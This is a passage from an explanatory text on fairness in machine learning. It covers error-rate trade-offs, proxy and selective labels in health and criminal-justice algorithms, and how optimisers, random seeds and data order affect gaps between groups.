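The identity follows from counting. Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

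| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged (so that 60% of flags are correct) | 233 | 140 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Flagged people are equally likely to have the outcome in either group, and the model misses the same share of cases in both. But people without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate.

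The dispute over COMPAS was about gaps like this one. Both sides can accept the same numbers and still disagree about whether to compare people with the same score or people who did not reoffend. They may also disagree about the base rates, because arrest records may not accurately reflect who reoffended.

Better features can shrink the gap even if the base rates stay the same. If they raised the PPV to 0.9 and lowered the FNR to 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 0.10 and 0.04, and the gap would fall from 27 percentage points to 6.

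A gap in error rates does not prove that one group is harder to predict. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) measured both error rates and AUC, which does not depend on where a model sets its threshold for flagging a patient. They tested 117 chest X-ray models in two US hospitals, using one threshold per model for all patients. AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups for any model in either hospital, but false positive rates did for 107 models in one hospital and 54 in the other. The median gaps between the groups with the highest and lowest rates were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, respectively.

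Among patients under 40 in one hospital, the models wrongly flagged fewer X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients than from White patients (a median of 13 versus 28 in 100), but they also detected fewer real findings (50 versus 70 in 100). This happens when one group's scores are lower overall and the same threshold is applied to everyone. Pretraining on racially balanced data did not remove the gaps.

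Unlike racial groups, age groups within hospitals differed significantly in AUC in 64 of the 117 models, so changing the threshold would not be enough. Moderate racial differences could also have gone undetected. In one hospital, the median racial difference in AUC was 0.060, but a difference typically had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests.

### Why some patients are harder to diagnose

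Petersen and colleagues give several medical reasons why the achievable accuracy might differ between groups. Ultrasound images are often poorer in patients with obesity. Hormone levels affect many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women, so a model without hormone measurements may lack more of the relevant information for women. Older patients more often have several illnesses at once. In each case, a different measurement might help more than a larger dataset.

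More data from the harder group may not be the best way to help it. In an earlier study of Alzheimer's disease, Petersen's team replaced some of the men in the training data with women and found slightly better performance for both sexes. They suggest that a model can learn more about both groups from the group with cleaner data, as happened with the red digits in Colored MNIST.

A performance gap between men and women that seems to come from anatomy can come from the dataset instead. Some models that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, did worse on women even when researchers trained them only on women. Petersen and colleagues suggested that breast tissue might obscure the lungs on X-rays. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation and found little support for it. The gaps remained when the team cropped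 out the lower two fifths of each image to remove the breasts. Models also did better on men in one collection of X-rays and better on women in another. A large gap appeared only when the team tested models on one particular collection, regardless of which collection they had trained them on.

Chest drains are one possible factor. Doctors use them to treat pneumothorax, so many X-rays of patients with the condition show a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models were more likely to judge patients without a drain healthy. If a dataset contains more untreated women than untreated men, a model that relies on drains will miss the condition in more women, even if their lungs are no harder to read. Training on one group alone therefore measures how hard that group is to diagnose in a particular dataset, which may differ from how hard it is in general.

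Heart disease shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) rebuilt published models for two small datasets. In both, the models missed more cases among women. The researchers then balanced the sexes by generating synthetic records for women from real ones.

| Missed cases, using all features | Women | Men |
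|---|---|---|
| Heart failure deaths, original data | 36% | 28% |
| Heart failure deaths, balanced data | 85% | 67% |
| Coronary disease, original data | 25% | 13% |
| Coronary disease, balanced data | 5% | 12% |

Balancing widened the gap for heart failure and reversed it for coronary disease. Neither result is strong evidence about heart disease in women. The heart failure data contained only 105 women, of whom 34 died. The reported sample sizes also suggest that the researchers added synthetic records of women before setting aside the test cases, so some test cases may have been synthetic. As Straw and colleagues acknowledge, synthetic records add no new information, and their study cannot establish whether women needed a more complex model or their outcomes were less predictable from these features.

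For coronary disease, a fairness method that penalises unequal error rates reduced the gap in missed cases from 28 to 19 percentage points but lowered overall accuracy from 86.3% to 82.9%.

Larger models still have gaps between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a model trained on both images and text. Its rate of missed diagnoses differed between the sexes by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 X-ray findings, and by up to 24 points. Between the youngest and oldest adults, the rate differed by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48. The rate depends on both the decision threshold and how hard the cases are to diagnose, so these figures alone do not show which caused the gaps.

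However, errors do not always differ by sex. *Evaluating sex bias in artificial intelligence-based echocardiographic analysis* compared automated heart ultrasound measurements with clinicians' assessments. Errors did not differ significantly between men and women for five of the seven measurements. Of the other two, one had larger errors for men and the other for women.

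## Labels that misstate the outcome for one group

Estimating how hard a group's outcomes are to predict requires accurate records, because the estimate compares predictions with recorded outcomes. Often the records describe something other than the outcome that matters. Courts use arrests as a proxy label for committing another crime, and health systems use spending as a proxy label for needing care. If a proxy label misstates the outcome more for one group than for another, a model can predict the label perfectly and still be unfair.

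### How the error reaches the score

Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy and e the error in the proxy:

Y′ = Y + e

With enough data, a good model learns the average value of the proxy among people with the same features x. If those features reveal that a person belongs to group g, the average is

E[Y′ | x, g] = E[Y | x, g] + b_g

where b_g is the average error in that group, which for simplicity is the same at every x. The training data contain only the sum, so the model cannot separate the outcome from the error. When people in groups A and B get the same score, the average true outcome is higher in group B by b_A − b_B.

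In a hypothetical example, a health system measures need by the cost of the care a patient ought to receive. Patients in group A get all the care they need, while patients in group B get $2,000 less per year than they need. Two patients, one from each group, both need $10,000 of care this year. A model correctly predicts spending of $10,000 for the patient from group A and $8,000 for the patient from group B. If a support programme admits only patients with predicted spending above $9,000, it rejects the patient from group B.

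Leaving group membership out of the data usually doesn't help, because the model can infer it from other features, and past spending has the same error as future spending. If no other feature revealed membership and the groups were the same size, the model would predict $9,000 for both patients.

Random errors that average zero in both groups leave b_g at zero, and more data reduces their effect. More data does not reduce a systematic error, and can even spread it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that when a disadvantaged group's labels were even mildly biased, leaving the group out of the training set could be better for its members than including them. Collecting more examples from the group with worse results, the usual remedy, can therefore make those results worse if nobody checks the labels first.

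### Health costs in place of health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

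The team had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Since these counts depend on doctors' diagnoses, the team also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

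However, the algorithm predicted costs with nearly equal accuracy for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs in the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The bias came from the relationship between cost and illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

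A simulation estimated the effect on enrolment by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year, which a real algorithm would have to predict, so the 46.5% is a benchmark rather than a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve.

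A more realistic test was to train new models on the same patients and features but with different labels. The table describes each model's top 3% of patients.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
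| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Choosing illness as the label nearly doubled the Black share but made the forecast of costs less accurate. Whether that loss of accuracy matters depends on the programme's purpose. Illness is itself a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from extra care. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, but some very sick patients may benefit little.

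The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem, finding 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, keeping the features and the training method the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

On the day the study came out, New York's financial and health authorities told UnitedHealth Group to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Their letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

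Researchers have since used the case to test methods for choosing labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method that measures how learnable each candidate label is for each group. With data on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, it could identify the least biased of the three labels in the table. AEquity can find a better label only if someone has already proposed it, and health systems may not be looking for one. Runquist (2026) warns in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that they are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity.

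### Why extra features can make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that when the label is a proxy, adding a feature can improve a model's predictions of the proxy while making its predictions of the true outcome worse. Developers run this risk when they give a model every feature they have, as they often do, and expect it to ignore the useless ones.

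Their main example concerns arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, yet more likely to be arrested. A model trained to predict arrests will therefore raise this person's risk score when it should lower it.

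Let X be the features already in the model and Z the one under consideration. If the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out lowers the average squared error on the true outcome whenever Z's correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs among people with the same X. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If c is the weight the model gives to Z, their theorem implies that adding Z changes the error on the true outcome by

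c × (Cov(Y′, Z | X) − 2 Cov(Y, Z | X))

Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together, averaged over people with the same X. If Z is associated with higher values of the proxy, adding Z does harm unless its covariance with the true outcome is at least half its covariance with the proxy.

The appendix to the 2023 version by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues gives equations from which the size of the effect can be calculated. Policing (Z), past and future behaviour (B₀ and B₁) and past and future arrests (A₀ and A₁) all have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Arrests depend on policing and behaviour:

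A₁ = 0.4Z + 0.4B₁ + chance

Past arrests follow the same rule, and past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the average squared errors are:

| Model trained on arrests uses | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1. The model with more information therefore predicts arrests better, but it predicts behaviour less accurately than the average does.

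Neighbourhood still helps predict behaviour in this example. The best linear prediction of behaviour is 0.19A₀ − 0.08Z, which gives policing a small negative weight, whereas training on arrests produces 0.08A₀ + 0.37Z. If neighbourhood does affect behaviour, the case for including it is stronger, but with these settings leaving it out remains better until that effect is almost as strong as the direct effect of policing on arrests (about 0.38 against 0.4).

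Zanger-Tishler's team also used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows which of these people went on to offend without being caught, so the team simulated offending with the formula

chance of offending = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

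where logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability, and Z is 1 in a heavily policed area and 0 elsewhere. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance is 43% outside such an area. With ρ = −0.5, it is 31% inside one. The model without location ranked people better when ρ was negative, and the model with location did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Since the offending is simulated, the experiment cannot settle whether a court should use location. It identifies the assumption on which the answer depends.

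For health care, they could check predictions against recorded illness, using a synthetic version of Obermeyer's data. They trained one model to predict costs from all 150 features and another from 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. However many places the programme had, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more people who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, as well as more Black patients.

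This is consistent with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof that every simple rule can be improved, because their scores are averages of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues likewise proved that, given unlimited data, extra features do no harm when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. The argument for dropping a feature applies only when the proxy's error is systematic and we know something about its source.

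### Outcomes that nobody checks

Labels can also mislead when an organisation sees outcomes only for the people it selected. Mortgage lenders do not see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and courts do not see whether detained defendants would have offended if released. Researchers call the resulting records selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that testing a lending model on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

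In medicine, a missing outcome is often recorded as a negative one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as the true outcome multiplied by 1 if someone observed it and by 0 otherwise. A patient never tested for diabetes therefore has the same record as a patient without it. Suppose 10% of each of two groups have a disease, and doctors find 80% of the cases in group A but only 40% in group B. The recorded rates are 8% and 4%, so the label understates the disease rate by 2 percentage points in group A and 6 in group B.

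*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared two models for finding undiagnosed diabetes, one trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on blood-test results. Each model selected 10% of the undiagnosed participants for testing. Among non-white participants whose blood test indicated diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses found 32% and the one trained on blood tests found 89%. The share found among white participants did not differ between the models.

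The improvement came mainly from testing more people. The model trained on blood tests selected 74% of the non-white participants, compared with 26% for the other model, and the share of cases found rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of tests. With either model, only about 3% of the non-white participants selected had a positive result. The new label corrected how tests were divided between groups but did little to improve selection within the non-white group.

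### When decisions create the next labels

A model's decisions can determine which outcomes people record, and those records can become training labels for the next model. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 members, including 100 in each group with an undiagnosed disease. A clinic can test 1,000 people a year. In the first year, it tests 600 randomly chosen people from group A and 400 from group B, and finds 60 cases in A and 40 in B. Its records list untested people as healthy.

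A model trained on these records predicts a rate of 6% in group A and 4% in group B. If the clinic divides the next year's tests in the same proportion and the rates stay the same, it will again find 60 and 40 cases, which seems to confirm the model. If the clinic instead tests the people with the highest scores, all 1,000 tests go to group A. The new records show 100 cases in group A and none in group B, although the illness is equally common in both groups.

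Counting cases only among tested people would solve the problem in the first year, since the rate is 10% in both groups. This works because the clinic chose whom to test at random within each group. But doctors normally test patients they already suspect are ill, and their suspicions may be more accurate for one group.

Care programmes try to prevent hospital stays but increase spending on primary care and help at home, so enrolling a patient can change the cost label used in the next round of training. Obermeyer's team had to consider this feedback. The team also checked that the programme had not had a large effect on the health measures, because otherwise it could not have used those measures to judge the scores.

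Human review may do little to break the loop. In the hospital studied, 19.2% of patients enrolled in the programme were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not statistically significantly different. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9%.

Fairness rules can fail in the same way when an organisation applies them repeatedly. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision-maker that tries to make groups equally qualified over time but sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. If it measures qualification only among them, it can meet the target by accepting similar people from each group while the groups as a whole remain unequal.

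### Checking the label itself

Test data usually come from the same records as training data, so they contain the same error. In the example with $2,000 of missing care, the model's forecasts match recorded spending in both groups, so it passes a test of calibration by group. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check as a measure in the Obermeyer case.

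Fairness constraints that use the biased label do not avoid the problem. In simulated lending data with biased labels, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that every such constraint failed to correct the bias. Demographic parity, which ignores the label, removed the gaps between groups when the label error was a uniform shift, but not in general.

An auditor therefore needs information from outside the label. The easiest source is often a second measure the organisation already has, such as the blood tests in Obermeyer's hospital records. Most of the work is linking the records and getting permission to use them. But records contain test results only for people who had the test, and the second measure may have its own error. For example, Black and South Asian people can have higher results on HbA1c, a common blood test for diabetes, than other people with the same blood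 sugar level. *The Label Is Not the Disease* acknowledges that this may account for part of its result.

Following up a random sample avoids selection bias because chance decides who gets checked. Testing 400 people from each group for a disease that affects 10% of them would estimate each group's rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimating the share of cases a model misses takes far more tests. If 3% of people have the disease, 1,000 tests find about 30 cases, and the estimated share can be off by as much as 18 percentage points.

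To collect a random sample, a bank must approve some loan applicants it would normally reject. If it lends $5,000 to each of 400 such people and 30% of them repay nothing, it loses $600,000. A court would have to release some people whom a judge would otherwise have detained, and they could commit crimes, so a random sample may be unacceptable there. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that even a sample too small for training can be used to decide which features to leave out.

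Experts can relabel the data if the original evidence still exists, as it often does with X-rays. At five minutes per image, relabelling 2,000 images takes one specialist about 167 hours, and a second opinion on each image doubles that. The new labels are better only if the experts don't share the original bias, so they should preferably work without seeing the old label or the patient's group.

Software can reduce the work by flagging labels that differ from a model's predictions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this on medical images in which the outlines drawn for one group were systematically wrong. The method detected the affected group and the direction of the error when the bias was moderate. Its signal weakened when the bias was total, because the predictions of a model that has learned the error match the labels.

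## Training choices and chance

Even with accurate labels and plenty of examples from every group, two developers can train models that are equally accurate overall but have different gaps between groups. If groups A and B are the same size, a model that classifies 87% of group A and 83% of group B correctly has the same overall accuracy, 85%, as one that classifies 85% of each group correctly. Training minimises the average error over everyone, so it doesn't favour either model.

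Other factors then determine which model the developer gets. They include the network's architecture (how its units and layers are arranged), the optimiser (the rule that uses the slope of the loss to update the parameters), the learning rate (the step size) and data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as rotations). Another is the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices during training.

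### Many models with the same accuracy

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, use the term model multiplicity for the existence of several models that are equally accurate on a task but differ in their predictions for individuals or in aggregate properties. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition. Applied to gaps between groups, it requires that two models h₁ and h₂ satisfy

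|acc(h₁) − acc(h₂)| ≤ ε and |gap(h₁) − gap(h₂)| > δ

With ε at half a percentage point and δ at 2 points, the two models above qualify, because their gaps of 4 and 0 points differ by more than 2. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how much fairness can vary among models of nearly equal accuracy. They start from the most accurate possible predictor, which approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of the good outcome. Reversing the decision about a person whose chance is pᵢ reduces the expected number of correct decisions by |2pᵢ − 1|. The reduction is 0.1 for an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying and 0.8 for one with a 90% chance.

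Reversing decisions about borderline applicants therefore reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, half from each group, and the lender will accept a loss of half a percentage point in accuracy, or 5 correct decisions. If each reversal loses 0.1 correct decisions on average, the lender can reverse 50. Refusing 25 more people in one group and approving 25 more in the other changes each group's approval rate by 5 percentage points and the gap between the rates by 10.

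Dai and colleagues removed the gap in positive prediction rates between groups by giving up less than half a percentage point of accuracy on two of their three datasets, which covered German credit applicants and health insurance records. On the third, which covered income in US census records, they had to give up slightly more than 2 points. Models drawn at random from those with similar accuracy had much larger gaps than the fairest one. A developer who selects on accuracy alone is therefore unlikely to choose one of the fairest models, which supports the legal duty to search for less discriminatory models that Kim, Black and colleagues (2024) propose in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*.

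These figures are optimistic because the method treats any list of decisions as a model, including lists no ordinary training method would produce. It also uses group membership to choose whose decision to reverse.

A gap in accuracy can vary much less than a gap in approval rates. When a model is near the best possible predictor, reversing any decision lowers expected accuracy for someone and raises it for nobody. If two groups are the same size and overall accuracy is allowed to fall by half a percentage point, one group's accuracy can fall by at most 1 point. The gap can therefore shrink by at most 1 point, and only by lowering accuracy for the group with the higher accuracy. Most real models are less accurate than the best possible predictor, so training choices can still affect the gap.

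### A simple problem with two optimisers

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for every parameter. Adaptive optimisers such as RMSProp and Adam adjust each parameter's step to the recent size of its slope. If g is the slope for a parameter w, RMSProp updates a running average v of the squared slope and then moves w:

v ← γv + (1 − γ)g²

w ← w − ηg/√v

Here η is the learning rate and γ, typically 0.9, sets how slowly the average changes. Adam also averages the recent slopes themselves.

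Kolahdouzi, Gunes and Etemad (2025), in *Some Optimizers are More Equal*, argue that adaptive optimisers tend to produce fairer models than SGD. They begin with a model with one parameter, w. The loss is ½(w − 1)² for group 0 and ½(w + 1)² for group 1, so the best value of w is 1 for group 0 and −1 for group 1. The losses differ by 2|w|, so w = 0 is the fairest value.

Each training step uses one randomly chosen person, who belongs to group 0 with probability p₀ and to group 1 with probability p₁. With p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.9, the average slope is zero at w = p₀ − p₁ = −0.8. The random choices keep w moving around that point. Kolahdouzi and colleagues approximated its long-run distribution for each optimiser by a bell curve:

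| | Centre | Variance | Variance at η = 0.1, p₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | p₀ − p₁ | 4ηp₀p₁ | 0.036 |
| RMSProp | p₀ − p₁ | 2η√(p₀p₁) | 0.060 |

The paper's first theorem states that RMSProp is more likely than SGD to end at w = 0 once the imbalance between the groups passes a threshold. In 1,000 simulated runs with p₀ = 0.1, about 10% of the RMSProp runs ended within 0.2 of zero, while SGD runs rarely did. With p₀ = 0.3, the two optimisers behaved more alike.

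However, both curves have the same biased centre. RMSProp reaches the fair point more often only because its curve is wider, which also makes it end far beyond −0.8 in the unfair direction more often. The average difference between the groups' losses is about 1.6 with either optimiser. By the same formulas, SGD with a learning rate of 0.167 would have the same curve as RMSProp with 0.1.

The result also depends on unequal sampling, since the curves are identical if the groups are equally common. At a 40:60 split with η = 0.1, the formulas slightly favour SGD.

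The formulas don't fully explain the simulations either. In some further runs, SGD had a larger learning rate than RMSProp (0.1 against 0.01, or 0.2 against 0.1). The formulas then give SGD the wider curve, yet Kolahdouzi and colleagues report that RMSProp still ended near zero more often when p₀ was 0.1. Some runs with small steps may not have had time to settle.

The other two theorems cover more general models but only a single training step. Their proofs assume that √v is greater than 1, so dividing by it makes every step smaller. The second theorem is that updates based on the two groups differ no more under RMSProp than under SGD. The third is that the worst-case increase in the demographic parity gap, approximated by the difference in losses, has an upper bound no higher than SGD's. SGD with a smaller learning rate would have both properties. In the one-parameter problem, √v settles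 near 0.6, which makes the steps larger, so these theorems cannot explain the first theorem's result.

### Optimisers on real pictures

Kolahdouzi and colleagues then trained four image networks to recognise happy faces in CelebA, gender in FairFace and everyday objects in COCO, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimiser. They mostly measured fairness as the ratio of the lowest group's rate to the highest group's, so 100% means the two rates are equal.

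Adam and RMSProp usually scored higher than SGD on fairness measures. With ResNet-18 on FairFace, for example, Adam scored 80% for equal opportunity across age groups and SGD scored 72%. On COCO, SGD and RMSProp both scored zero for equalised odds. This measure takes the worst ratio across all categories, so a model scores zero if it never recognises one rare object for one gender.

The strongest evidence comes from training a small vision transformer on CelebA ten times with each optimiser. Models trained with the adaptive optimisers were significantly fairer on all three measures, for both gender and age, and accuracy was between 91% and 92% in the main comparison. Reducing the share of men in the training data from 42% to 22% and then to 2% increased RMSProp's advantage, as the first theorem predicts.

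On FairFace, the adaptive optimisers also produced more accurate models. ResNet-18 reached about 90% accuracy with either of them and 86% with SGD. Some of the improvement in fairness may therefore come from better training overall rather than from any group-specific effect.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found that no optimiser was fairest in every case. Its benchmark, NH-Fair, covers seven image datasets and took more than 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs. The table gives the gap between two groups, in percentage points, for the six datasets about people. The gap is in accuracy for the first four datasets and in AUC for the two medical ones.

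| Dataset and task | Groups | SGD | Adam | AdamW | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, wavy hair | gender | 6.76 | 7.89 | 7.67 | 7.33 |
| UTKFace, gender | race | 3.30 | 2.26 | 2.72 | 3.59 |
| FairFace, race | gender | 1.86 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 1.50 |
| Facet, visible face | gender | 4.31 | 4.23 | 6.80 | 6.02 |
| HAM10000, malignant skin lesion | age | 4.11 | 4.53 | 3.40 | 5.27 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, malignant skin condition | skin type | 2.92 | 2.34 | 2.11 | 3.51 |

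SGD's advantage on CelebA is convincing, since the difference from Adam is more than three times the standard deviation between runs. Adam's advantage on Fitzpatrick17k is not convincing, because SGD's gap between skin-type groups had a standard deviation of 1.14 points, about twice the difference between the two optimisers. Adam also did slightly worse for whichever skin-type group had the lower AUC, scoring 87.91 against SGD's 88.39.

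Whether an optimiser is adaptive doesn't fully explain the results. Adagrad, which is also adaptive, had the widest gap on three of the six datasets. The conflicting CelebA results may come from the different tasks, since one team predicted happy expressions and the other predicted wavy hair. A developer could reasonably try several optimisers, but neither study justifies choosing one in advance for its fairness.

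### Which settings deserve the tuning time

Tan and colleagues also varied the batch size from 32 to 1,024 and the network's depth from 18 to 101 layers. For each setting, they calculated how much the average results varied across the options. The optimiser produced the largest variation in 23 of 35 comparisons across seven datasets and five measures of performance or fairness. They therefore recommend devoting most of the tuning budget to the optimiser and its learning rate.

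Some of that variation is chance. On HAM10000, the average gaps for the four optimisers had a standard deviation of 0.68 points. With the same optimiser, the gap varied by 1 to 3 points from run to run, so averages over five runs could vary by 0.68 points even if the optimiser had no effect.

Starting from pretrained weights improved overall performance, especially on small datasets, and generally helped the worse-off group. It did not consistently narrow the gap between groups, because the better-off group often improved too.

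The choice among trained models also affects fairness. On HAM10000, the model with the best overall performance had a gap of 5.30 points between the two groups. Tan and colleagues instead chose the model whose results came closest to the best seen for each group. This reduced the gap to 4.11 points and barely changed overall AUC (from 88.35 to 88.27). This selection method doesn't require changes to training, but it does require group labels for the validation data.

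Models tuned and selected this way were hard to beat, even with methods designed to reduce bias, and no method did best on every dataset. One bias-reduction method, GapReg, adds a penalty for unequal treatment to the loss. On CelebA it reduced the gap from 6.76 to 5.90 points, but accuracy for the worse-off group also fell, from 83.76% to 83.17%. On five of the seven datasets it lowered performance for both groups.

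Researchers who compare a new method with a poorly tuned ordinary model can therefore credit the method with gains that tuning would have produced. Comparisons with the ordinary models in NH-Fair can also understate a method's benefit to developers who never check results by group, because their own ordinary models may be much less fair.

### Augmentation and architecture

Augmentation trains the network on altered copies of its images so that it learns to ignore the alterations. This helps if the altered detail is irrelevant but does harm if some group's correct label depends on it. Colour changes are a risk in skin images, for example. Tan and colleagues used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations such as rotations and shifts, but left out colour changes because one of their datasets compares groups by skin type.

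RandAugment was the most dependable method in the benchmark, and it needs no group labels during training. The paper classifies it as improving results for both groups on all seven datasets and describes it as a route to fairness without harm. But the gap between groups narrowed on only two datasets and widened on the other five. On FairFace, it grew from 0.87 to 1.44 points because the worse-off group's accuracy rose from 66.34% to 67.69% while the other group's rose more. Whether that result is fairer depends on whether a developer cares more about the gap or about the worse-off group's performance.

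Before these benchmarks appeared, Dooley and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2023) that fairer architectures make face recognition fairer. Kolahdouzi and colleagues cite that work as evidence that a model's settings affect fairness. Adding layers does not seem to help. In NH-Fair, the gap on CelebA stayed between 6.8 and 7.2 points for networks with 18 to 101 layers, and the other datasets showed no consistent trend. Bell and Sagun's finding about width concerned k rather than the gap itself.

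Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models without training them on the tasks. They conclude that switching to another model family improves fairness more than choosing a larger model from the same family. Their averages only partly support this. Size can clearly matter, but a larger model may be either more or less fair. The gap in Gemma 3 fell from 10.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 2.1 at 12 billion, a change at least as large as the differences between models of similar size from different families. In LLaVA-1.6, the gap rose from 3.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 7.3 at 34 billion.

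### Seeds and the order of the data

Two training runs with identical data and settings can still produce different gaps between groups. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) traced most of this variation to the order in which the network processes its training examples. Training usually takes many passes through the data, called epochs, and software shuffles the examples before each one.

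The main task was to predict from US census records whether people earned at least $50,000, using a small network trained for 300 epochs. The fairness measure, average odds, is the mean of the differences between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate. Over 50 runs, it ranged from roughly 6% to 9%, while overall performance hardly changed.

To separate the sources of chance, the team trained 50 more networks with different starting parameters but the same data order, and another 50 with the same starting parameters but different data orders. They then compared how average odds rose and fell from epoch to epoch.

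| Task | Correlation between runs with the same data order | Correlation between runs with the same starting parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Census employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling faces in CelebA | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Networks that started from different parameters but received the data in the same order therefore had nearly the same fairness at each epoch. The pattern held for a larger network, a smaller batch size and a higher learning rate. It weakened under strong dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but remained clear. The networks were all small, and for CelebA they used features from a pretrained model, so starting parameters might matter more in a large network trained from scratch.

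The most recent batches have the greatest influence on fairness. When the team gave 1,000 trained models with different histories the same sequence of batches, their fairness scores converged in much less than one epoch. Predictions for women with high incomes, the smallest group, were almost twice as likely to change at least once during later training as those for any other combination of sex and income. Under-representation therefore makes a group's results less stable as well as less accurate.

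A developer could deliberately use the order of the training data to change a model's fairness. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished models for one more epoch in which the final batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. The models' fairness became competitive with that achieved by established methods for reducing bias. When the final batches contained three low earners for every high earner among the women, the fairness gap widened, even in models trained to reduce bias. Both orders used the same examples, so an auditor who counted the training data would find no difference.

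### What a single run can show

Chance on this scale makes comparisons between single runs unreliable. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.7 points across runs, and a researcher trains one model with a new method and one without it. The difference between the two gaps then has a standard deviation of about 1 point even if the method does nothing, so a 1-point improvement is weak evidence that the method works. With 20 runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the average gaps falls to 0.22 points.

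Ganesh and colleagues cite earlier work by Amir and colleagues on clinical text, in which methods for reducing bias brought no statistically significant improvement once the researchers accounted for randomness in training.

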